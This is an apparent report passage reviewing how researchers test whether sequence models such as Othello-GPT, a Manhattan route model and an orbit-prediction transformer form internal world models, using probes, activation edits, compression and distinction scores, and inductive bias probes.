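The untrained network is an important baseline because its random weights pass on enough information about the moves for a probe to reach an error of 26%. An error of 26% is therefore not evidence of learning, even though a probe that always answers "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The comparison also helps address the worry that a flexible probe works out the board by itself. The same kind of probe did poorly on the untrained network, so training must have put the information into a more usable form.

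Whether linear probes worked depended on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white.

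A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour of a disc is then

colour = m · t

with +1 for black and −1 for white. No linear function of m and t equals their product, so a linear probe can read m perfectly and still fail to read the colour. The relative labels also suit the task, since the rules are the same for both players.

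A probe may therefore fail because it tests for the wrong quantity. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives another example. Its model, trained on Sudoku solutions, represents the puzzle by the groups of cells that the rules constrain, whereas Othello-GPT has a feature for each square. A researcher who looked only for features of single cells could easily underestimate what the Sudoku model had learned.

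### Changing the board inside the network

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the board, but the model might not use it. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations until the probe reported a board B′ that differed from the true one in a single square:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activation vector, p(x) is the probe's reading of it, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the edit in successive layers because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. They then compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on B′, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

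Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a much simpler one. They added a fixed vector, taken from the linear probe, that points towards "mine", "yours" or "empty".

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a square, possible boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Changing a square, impossible boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
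| Swapping a disc's owner by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row shows the most impressive result. No legal game reaches those boards, so the model cannot have memorised what to do on them, yet its predictions followed the edited boards almost perfectly.

This step can also overturn a good probing result. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes board-game models in which the directions that affect the probe are almost at right angles to those that affect the next move, so changing what the probe reads would barely change the prediction. The probe agreed with the true board more closely than the models' own moves did, so judging the models by probe accuracy alone would have overrated them.

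It is slightly odd that a model trained to predict one move tracks the whole board, since many squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace this to how training adjusts the weights. The network uses the same weights at every point in the game, so a calculation learned because a square matters at move 30 also runs at move 20. Later positions can also use earlier activations, so training favors computing information before it is needed. In their Othello model, both mechanisms had a clear effect on how the model learned to represent squares irrelevant to the next move, but the immediate prediction did not. Probes also read those squares less accurately, so the internal board is probably weakest where the next move does not depend on it.

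### Local rules as a rival explanation

Othello-GPT could get its results from many small rules, each about a few squares. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for such rules inside the network. They counted 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal. For example, three lines run from a corner, and each has room for one to six trapped discs, which gives 18 patterns for that corner. Individual neurons in the later layers detected 75.2% of the patterns almost perfectly, usually as part of a group of patterns that make the same move legal.

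Lin and colleagues also found a rule that helps the model represent the board. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but the rule also fires when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners and edges are rarely legal early on. Their best guess is that the model is a collection of such rules, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

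Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from a few questions about the board. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern and checked moves that this pattern made legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the move legal. This tenfold difference shows that the neurons do roughly what the trees describe. But the move kept over 1% of its original probability in more than 90% of cases, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

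How much this weakens the case for a world model depends on what the rules do. A typical rule in layer 5 checks whether one square is empty, the next is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine", using a representation of the board computed in earlier layers. A program that checked every such pattern against a correct board would judge every move correctly, because the patterns together are the rule for legal moves written out in full. For this half of the task, judging moves from the board, local rules are an alternative to a compact algorithm but are compatible with a representation of the board.

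The rules that build the board are a bigger problem. If they are only usually right, the model may represent the wrong board state in positions where their errors do not cancel out, and tests on random games will seldom include such positions. Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post gave a reason to expect such rules. Updating the board after each move, the obvious method, takes up to 60 steps in a row. The network has eight layers and cannot feed a finished board from one move into the calculation for the next, so something like a bag of rules may be close to the best it can do.

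Nanda and colleagues found signs of another shortcut. From about move 30, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer of the model than the complete board did. Most empty squares are likely to be legal late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the model's internal board changed its late moves, reducing the average errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

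### Several rule sets in one model

To study what happens when a network has to learn two worlds at once, Chawla and colleagues invented three variants of Othello and trained models on 20 million random games of each, or on mixtures of two games.

- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.
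- Iago has the ordinary rules, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled.

Their score uses all the model's probabilities, which makes it stricter than checking the top move:

score = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

where P is the correct distribution over moves, Q is the model's, U gives every move the same probability, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly one distribution matches another. A perfect model scores 1 and a random guesser scores 0. Every model scored above 0.98.

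The mixed models shared a board representation across games. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. With Iago, the two sets of probe directions had a similarity of only 0.03, but a single rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98. Rotating random directions in the same way gives 0.68, so the rotation alone does not explain the full match. The network had learned the same structure under two sets of labels, which is hard to explain as memorization of particular token sequences.

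Some move sequences are legal in two games but lead to different boards. For example, when a move traps three discs, all three change colour in ordinary Othello, but the middle one stays the same in NoMidFlip. After such a sequence, the best prediction weights each game's legal moves by how likely that game is. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit, mostly in layers 4 and 5, that tracks which game is being played. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 0.48 of the total probability given to moves legal in just one of the two games. Steering the circuit one way raised this share to 0.68, and steering it the other way cut it to 0.01.

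The model represented both games' boards only when the training data often required it. Ordinary Othello and DelFlank diverge so quickly that only about 19 in 20 million random DelFlank games are still legal in both after ten moves. On sequences legal in both games, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%. The model in effect treated these sequences as ordinary Othello, although it played DelFlank nearly perfectly in typical games. These results come from one size of network and equal mixtures of two games, so they are weak evidence about a model that has to learn thousands of worlds from uneven data.

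### When pretrained models return

Yuan and Søgaard trained two versions of each of seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. One version started from random weights, and the other had already been trained on ordinary text. After training on the full set of random games, each of the 14 picked an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates of 2.8 to 5.5% for the versions that started from random weights and 3.8 to 6.2% for the pretrained ones.

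Using pretrained models brings back the risk of contamination, because Othello's rules are on the web and the championship games came from public sites. Pretraining usually made learning slower. After 2,000 random games, GPT-2's error rate was 74.4% with pretraining and 49.2% without. Mistral was an exception, with an error rate of 33.8% with pretraining and 48.2% without. It may have retained information about Othello, or pretraining may have made it better at learning sequences in general. A variant like NoMidFlip could help distinguish these explanations, because information about ordinary Othello would sometimes lead to the wrong board.

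Yuan and Søgaard also found that different models' activations matched closely after a linear mapping, with similarities of roughly 70 to 97%. This seems to be weaker evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. They consider it stronger, but the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 27 to 38% of the time on random games. Two networks could match closely because both track the move number and the occupied squares, even if neither represents the pieces' colours correctly.

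Another approach fine-tunes a pretrained model on an invented world. The 2026 benchmark *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* generates a network of causes and effects with simple true-or-false rules, describes examples of it in text, and fine-tunes language models on them. The tests include questions about what one observation suggests about another and what would happen if someone intervened. In a world where a lever opens a valve and the valve lights a lamp, for example, finding the valve open is evidence about the lever, but forcing it open by hand is not. The models learned individual rules but struggled to combine them into new chains, handle new scenario structures, and transfer what they had learned to related tasks. The paper concludes that the models learn local causal information without forming an accurate causal model.

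A pretrained model fine-tuned on an invented world can't recall that world from pretraining, but it still brings general ideas about causes and perhaps some unhelpful habits. Those habits probably don't fully explain the failures, because models trained from scratch can fail in a similar way. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) reports training small transformers to predict the next state in a world with inverse transitions, some of which were held out. The models correctly predicted 100% of the transitions in their training data and at most 0.4% of the held-out ones. Larger models, larger worlds and longer training made no difference. A model trained on the same paths with a compositional objective got 97%, so the failure came from the training method rather than a lack of information in the data.

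### From a game board to the actual world

Othello-GPT is good evidence that next-token training can produce a representation of state and that a model can use it to choose its output. The network was never given the board, and editing its activations changed its moves as the rules require. This is a counterexample to the claim that a text predictor can never get beyond surface statistics.

The Othello-GPT results do not show that a model trained on web text represents the actual world. Every token in Othello-GPT's training data is a legal move on the same small board, and the moves determine the state of the board exactly. Web text describes countless situations, omits most of the details of each, and is sometimes false. A chatbot also has far more parameters and training data than Othello-GPT, which could make a world model easier to learn or could let the chatbot store more local rules.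 The training data matter even within Othello. Vafa, Chen and colleagues retested the models and found that the one trained on championship games, unlike the one trained on random games, often treats the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it.

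## Choosing a measure of whether the model recovered the world

Training a network from scratch on an invented world removes most of the doubt about whether it is recalling answers, but the evaluator still has to decide what counts as having learned that world. Researchers have applied different measures to the same network, trained on the same clean data, and reached opposite conclusions.

### A player that ignores the board

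The most common measure is whether the model's predicted next move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues show that this can be misleading, using a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop discs into a seven-column grid and keep going until it is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column isn't full, so the state of the game is just the number of discs in each column.

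Now take a "model" that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7. With 1,000 rows, its prediction is legal in more than 99% of states. A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, which makes 1,001 possible counts, and only one of those means the column is full. The share of states with no full column is therefore

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

and in all of those states every guess is legal. The program that always answers "stay" in the frog's pond does even better, with a score of 100%.

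Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the world completely if, after every legal history, it gives positive probability to every legal move and no others. But a model can be nearly perfect at predicting legal next moves and still be far from recovering the world.

One way to make the test harder is to let an opponent choose the positions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* calls a chess model sound if its preferred move is legal after every legal sequence, and looks for counterexamples by playing against it. The model trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token made an illegal move in 17.2% of games when its opponent played the legal moves to which the model gave the highest probability. This rose to 67.3% against random legal moves and 97.2% against an opponent that tried to provoke an illegal reply. A legality score therefore depends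 heavily on how the positions are chosen. None of the 24 models tested was sound. Soundness also has the same weakness as the simpler test, because the "stay" program is sound.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues wanted a measure that covers longer sequences of actions. They assume that the world is a deterministic finite automaton, which means that it has finitely many states and each action permitted in a state leads to exactly one next state. The pond, Othello and a city's street network all qualify. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, published in the 1950s, implies that for any two different states in the smallest automaton for a given world, some sequence of actions is permitted from one but not the other.

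The shortest sequence that distinguishes two states may be long. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that is legal on only one of them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both. Their measures therefore compare the whole continuations that a model allows.

Three histories from the five-pad pond show how this works.

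| History | Frog ends on | Is "right, right" legal next? |
|---|---|---|
| A: "right, right, stay, left" | Pad 2 | Yes |
| B: "right" | Pad 2 | Yes |
| C: "right, right, right" | Pad 4 | No |

Compression tests pairs of histories that end in the same state, like A and B. The model should accept the same continuations after both. It accepts a continuation if it gives every call in it a probability above some threshold, usually 0.01. Suppose the model accepts "right, right, right" after B, but after A it gives the last call a probability of only 0.004. The model fails on this pair because it treats the same pad as two different ones.

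Distinction concerns histories that end in different states, like A and C. A model that has the right states accepts "right, right" after A and rejects it after C. Let D be the set of shortest continuations that the rules allow after A but not after C, and let Dₘ be the set that the model separates in this way. Then

distinction recall = share of D that the model also separates

distinction precision = share of Dₘ that the rules also separate

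The "stay" program accepts only "stay" after every history. Because it treats all histories alike, it gets a perfect compression score but a recall of zero. Compression is therefore not much use as a measure without distinction.

Nobody can check every continuation, so for compression, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations from the model after one history and check every step of each after the other history. A single step below the threshold fails the whole pair, which matters a good deal when interpreting the scores.

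### Routes through Manhattan

Their main test used a street network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training sequence gives a taxi's origin, its destination and a list of turns such as "N, NE, E". A state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. They trained transformers from scratch on 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million shortest paths with simulated traffic, or 91 million random walks.

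| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two columns of scores suggest that all three models learned Manhattan's street network. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time. But the other columns suggest that the two models trained on sensible routes learned very little of the network, and that the random-walk model learned most of it.

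To see whether this matters in practice, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. These are the shares of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

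The drop in the share of valid routes from 0.99 to 0.69 fits a model that almost never recovers from a wrong turn. The average shortest-path route in the training data has about 38 turns, so if each turn has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 68% of routes that long contain no detour, which is close to the share that were valid. The share was similar, at 66%, in a harsher version that replaced turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

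The random-walk model was trained on more data than the others and was about seventeen times larger than the shortest-path model. But size can't be the main reason it did better, because the noisy shortest-path model was just as large and did about as badly as the shortest-path model.

The threshold is a more awkward problem because it treats an unlikely action as if it were illegal. A model trained on shortest paths is likely to give a tiny probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. When Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds, the random-walk model's scores changed a lot.

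| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The paper correctly notes that the model falls short at every threshold it tried, but the shortfall is much smaller at 0.0001 than at the 0.01 used for the headline result. For the shortest-path models, no threshold tried produced good scores on all three measures, so the conclusion that they fall short is better supported.

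### Reopening the random-walk model

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the map of New York. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the same model and found what they call a highly faithful map.

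They averaged the activations for each intersection and identified the taxi's position by finding the closest average. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They also trained a separate probe for each direction of travel to predict which intersection a legal turn would lead to. These probes were 89.2% accurate on starting points left out of the probes' training.

Beckmann and colleagues also checked that the model uses the map. They put the taxi one move from its goal, then edited the activations to represent a different intersection, also one move from the goal but needing a different turn. The model chose the correct turn for the edited position in 93% of 200 scenes. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it 8% of the time when the edit represented a random intersection instead.

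This model fails the compression test about half the time. To find out why, Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. The model's activations gave the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. They then kept pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination.

| Moves from the shared intersection to the goal | Compression | Illegal moves per thousand |
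|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 1.18 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

The model recognised that the two routes ended in the same place in 99.8% of cases. Only the length of the continuations changed. With a distant goal, the test covers 30 continuations of about 85 moves each, or roughly 2,500 turns, and an error at any one of them can make the pair fail.

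The errors mostly arise because the model represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for another can exceed it, and the model makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such states make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the states in the test used to reconstruct the map, but they account for 57.4% of the illegal moves in that test. These errors aren't random, which may be why Vafa and colleagues' control, a true map with random errors added at the same rate, looked much cleaner than the reconstructed map.

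This is good evidence that a low compression score doesn't prove a map is missing. The score is still valid, because a passenger on a long trip cares whether the turns are legal, whatever causes the errors. The explanation is also incomplete, because when Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every move, compression rose only from 0.524 to 0.691.

For the models trained on shortest paths, the internal evidence agrees with the compression measure. By the closest-average method, only 12.7% of intersections were readable at least 90% of the time in the shortest-path model, and 17.1% in the noisy one. Vafa and colleagues' linear probe, however, identified the position in the shortest-path model with 91% accuracy. The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a trained probe can use any direction in the activations that separates the intersections, whereas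 the closest-average method works only if each intersection has its own distinctive activation.

Even two tests of the same internal feature can conflict. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which should encourage it to compress different histories into the same state. Beckmann and colleagues compared such a model with an ordinary one of the same size, both trained on random walks. On the probe for where streets lead, the ordinary model scored 81.9% and the new one 94.8%. In their other street test, they wrote an intersection into the activations, fed the model a turn, and checked whether the correct next intersection was among the five whose signals grew most. On this test, the ordinary model scored 39.7% and the new one only 17.5%. Their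 compression scores were similar, at 0.523 and 0.556. Whether the new training method improved the model's street map therefore depends on which measure one trusts.

One can also apply compression and distinction to the model's internals. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares the sets of neurons that are active after two prompts. Its distinction score is the number of neurons active after only one of the prompts, divided by the number active after at least one. On state-tracking problems, a transformer that wrote out its intermediate steps did well on both measures. This version needs no probability threshold or long continuations, but it can't show whether later steps make good use of the neurons.

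### Othello boards and seating puzzles

Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran these tests on the two Othello-GPT models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic random games. The results are useful because one model passes. If every model failed, the tests might be too strict.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% random detours | Valid games, 10% random detours |
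|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Both models produced valid games on their own, and they look similar on legality and probing tests. The synthetic model recovered the game almost completely by every measure in the table, while the championship model never passed the compression test.

The test was harder for the championship model than for the other model. Vafa and colleagues took their boards from random games, which reach positions that good players avoid. Good players also avoid legal moves that lose, so a model of their play may give such moves probabilities below the 0.01 threshold. Neither point explains the detour results, however, because the detour test requires only that the model's own moves be legal. The model may have learned a fair amount about boards that occur in tournaments, but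 it didn't learn the rules in a form that works on other boards.

Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to eight large language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Three people sit in three seats, and statements narrow down who sits where. A state is the set of arrangements still possible. "Ann is in seat 1 and Bob is in seat 2" leaves only one arrangement, and "Cal is in seat 3 and Bob is one seat away from Cal" leaves the same one, so a model should judge any further statement the same way after either description.

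The models solved 77% to 100% of the puzzles when the statements fully determined the arrangement. Their compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, and their distinction recall ranged from 0.18 to 0.57. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40% on compression, but their table lists 0.53 for the largest Qwen 1.5 model.

These scores slightly understate the models' consistency, because a model fails if it is inconsistent about any one of five further statements. If GPT-4's verdicts were independent, its score of 0.21 would mean that it was consistent on about 73% of individual statements, since 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21. That is still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements. Seating puzzles are also common, so training on similar ones could have taught the models to solve them without teaching them to keep track of the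 possible arrangements. The models are now several generations old, and newer ones might do much better.

### What a model extrapolates from a few examples

All of these tests examine a model on the task it already does. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues test a model on a new task. Their inductive bias probe relies on the idea that a small set of examples never determines the right answer for new cases, so how a learner answers those cases reveals its assumptions. A model that has learned a world should assume that the answer depends on the world's states.

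They tested this on the frog's pond under another name, a walker on a line with up to five positions. In the pond, the procedure goes like this. Give each pad a random label, say 1 for pads 1, 3 and 4 and 0 for pads 2 and 5. Fine-tune the model on 100 histories with their labels. Then ask it to label new histories. If it has learned the pads, it should give histories A and B the same label, because both end on pad 2. Repeat this with 100 different labelled sets and compute two scores:

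R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB is a model's inductive bias towards respecting state, and D-IB is its inductive bias towards distinguishing state. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0. A model that gives every history the same label gets a perfect R-IB but a very low D-IB, so we again need both measures.

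These are the transformer's results with and without pretraining on next-token prediction. The last column gives its accuracy when trained on the related task of predicting which colour has more discs on the Othello board.

| Transformer | Pond: R-IB | Pond: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB | Which colour leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sequences first | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |
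| Started from random weights | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |

The trained transformer's top prediction was legal 100% of the time in the pond and 99.9% in Othello, but the model showed only a modest tendency to rely on the state. In the pond, this tendency was much stronger in the LSTM, an older type of network, which scored 0.782 and 0.921.

In the Othello columns, the transformer that had never seen a game matched or beat the game-trained one on both parts of the probe, but it scored about 20 points lower on the related task. Training on games evidently taught the other transformer something useful about boards that the probe did not detect.

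Vafa and colleagues argue that the probe predicts such transfer, reporting correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and accuracy on three related tasks. But they report only the size of each correlation. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes but negative signs, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the related tasks. One untrained network, whose D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio of about 23, strongly influences these results. The figures don't support using the ratio to predict which model will transfer well.

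In a more convincing analysis, Vafa and colleagues split the pairs of different Othello boards into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 when the legal moves matched and 0.625 when they differed, so it confused boards with matching moves more often. In the pond, the model was likewise worse at separating pads 2, 3 and 4 from one another. Both results make sense for a network trained to predict one step ahead.

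Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping inside the Manhattan model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar activations. That model also has an accurate map. When it mistakes one intersection for another, the grouping makes an illegal turn less likely, because a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one too.

### A planet model without Newton's law

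The inductive bias probe is best known for its results on orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them, but Isaac Newton's law explained them and applied to much else. The researchers wanted to know whether what the transformer had learned was more like Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law.

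In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its star, which should follow

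F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to work out what law the predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include the distance at all. A simple method that looked up the most similar true states recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

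Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law certainly appears many times in these models' training data, but this contamination didn't help them, presumably because they didn't recognise that the law applied.

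### Two replies

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the orbit model. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and gave every bin its own random starting vector, so neighbouring bins began as unrelated as distant ones. Even after 20 billion training tokens, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. A model that represents position this imprecisely can't compute distances accurately, let alone forces.

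Liu and colleagues gave their transformers continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors wouldn't snowball. They then varied how many past positions the model could see. Newton's law suggests that two should be enough, because for a short time step Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

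| Past positions visible | Probe for the force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The model represented the force, as Newton would, when given two positions, and the ellipse, as Kepler would, when given a hundred. The Keplerian model made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise, so an evaluator who compared the two on prediction error would choose it over the Newtonian one.

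This shows that the original failure was not inevitable for transformers, but the R² of 0.999 is weaker evidence for a Newtonian model than it appears. Rearranging the equation gives the acceleration as a simple sum of the predicted position and the last two positions, so any network that predicts well from two positions has more or less computed the acceleration. The result therefore nearly fails Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for an emergent world model, which is that no equally simple function could get the answer from the output.

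Liu and colleagues also used the same central mass for every orbit. If the stars had different masses, as in the original experiment, two positions wouldn't be enough, because a planet can have the same position and speed around a heavy star as around a light one. They used linear probes rather than the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether their Newtonian model would pass the test that the original model failed.

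Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the measurement is at fault, because fine-tuning changes the weights and can destroy what the evaluator is trying to find. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of predicting the force, using 50 sets of systems unlike the training data.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
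| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen model | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, individual neurons tracked the planet's speed and distance less well than before, but they still tracked mass. Internò and colleagues trace this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. With so little variety, the model could do well on the examples without keeping everything it had learned.

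That is a fair objection to the part of the original study that used our solar system, where all the planets orbit one Sun. It applies less well to the force-law experiment, where Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on about 9,000 systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and still got a nonsensical law. The frozen probe didn't yield Newton's law exactly either. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave a 1/r² term plus a leftover term that depends on the distance and the star's mass.

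Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model had learned before the test. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predict simulated supernovae, none of which had learned to predict them well. As expected, a frozen probe for the total internal energy correlated only weakly with the truth, at about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 because the network learned the new task during the test.

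The two sides are partly measuring different things. A frozen probe shows that the information is there for someone who knows what to look for, while the inductive bias probe shows whether the model relies on that information when it learns something new. Internò and colleagues' results make a bad score on the inductive bias probe hard to interpret without checking whether the fine-tuning caused it. Running a frozen probe before and after fine-tuning would be an easy way to check.

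### Matching the measure to the claim

| Measure | A good score supports the claim that the model | A bad score could also come from |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next move | Obeys the rules in the positions tested | Very little, which makes failures informative |
| Opponent seeking illegal moves | Is hard to push into breaking the rules | Positions far from the training data |
| Compression, with distinction | Behaves as if it had the right states | A badly chosen threshold, or rare slips on long continuations |
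| Detours | Copes with states it wouldn't have reached itself | Positions far from the training data |
| Probe on frozen activations | Contains the information | The wrong labels, or information in a nonlinear form |
| Probe plus an edit to the activations | Uses the information | An edit that is too weak or in the wrong place |
| Inductive bias probe | Builds on those states when it learns a new task | Damage from fine-tuning, or a different but valid set of states |

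This report defines a world model as a representation that works for questions beyond the training task. No single row in the table tests both the representation and its use beyond that task. A probe with an edit gives the best evidence for the representation, while detours or a new task give the best evidence that it is usable elsewhere. The synthetic Othello model has good results of both kinds. The exception is a mediocre result on the inductive bias probe, which came from a separately trained Othello transformer. The random-walk Manhattan model has an accurate map but sometimes uses it incorrectly on long trips, a distinction lost if the result is reported simply as "a world model" or "no world model".

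For most of these measures, the evaluator must also be able to write down the true states. Testing compression requires knowing which histories are equivalent, and training a probe requires labels. The inductive bias probe uses examples drawn from a postulated world, and a model that had learned Kepler's ellipses would do badly if that world were built from Newton's forces. With a commercial chatbot, the evaluator can usually study only behaviour, sometimes without even token probabilities. The test then needs a world whose states the evaluator knows and that did not appear in the model's training data.

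## Testing existing models in newly invented environments

An evaluator who can only exchange messages with a commercial chatbot can still test it in an invented world. For example, the evaluator could add a rule to the five-pad pond, for the model to discover, that sends the frog back to pad 1 whenever it calls "stay" twice in a row. The model chooses the calls and sees where the frog ends up, exploring until it chooses to stop. The evaluator then asks questions whose answers depend on the hidden rule. One question could be where the frog ends up when fog covers the pond and it starts on pad 1 and calls "right, right, stay, stay" (pad 1). Another could be how the frog can get from pad 5 to pad 1 in two calls (by calling "stay" twice). The evaluator could also secretly change the rule during a session, so that the frog goes to pad 5 instead, and ask at which call the change first showed.

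A model's training data may include a lot about lines with two ends, but the model can find this rule only by experimenting. Such worlds are fairly easy to invent but have proved much harder to keep unfamiliar once a test becomes well known.

### Exploring first, answering later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, turn this procedure into a protocol that they call WorldTest. The model first explores an environment

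M = ⟨S, A, O, T, Ω⟩

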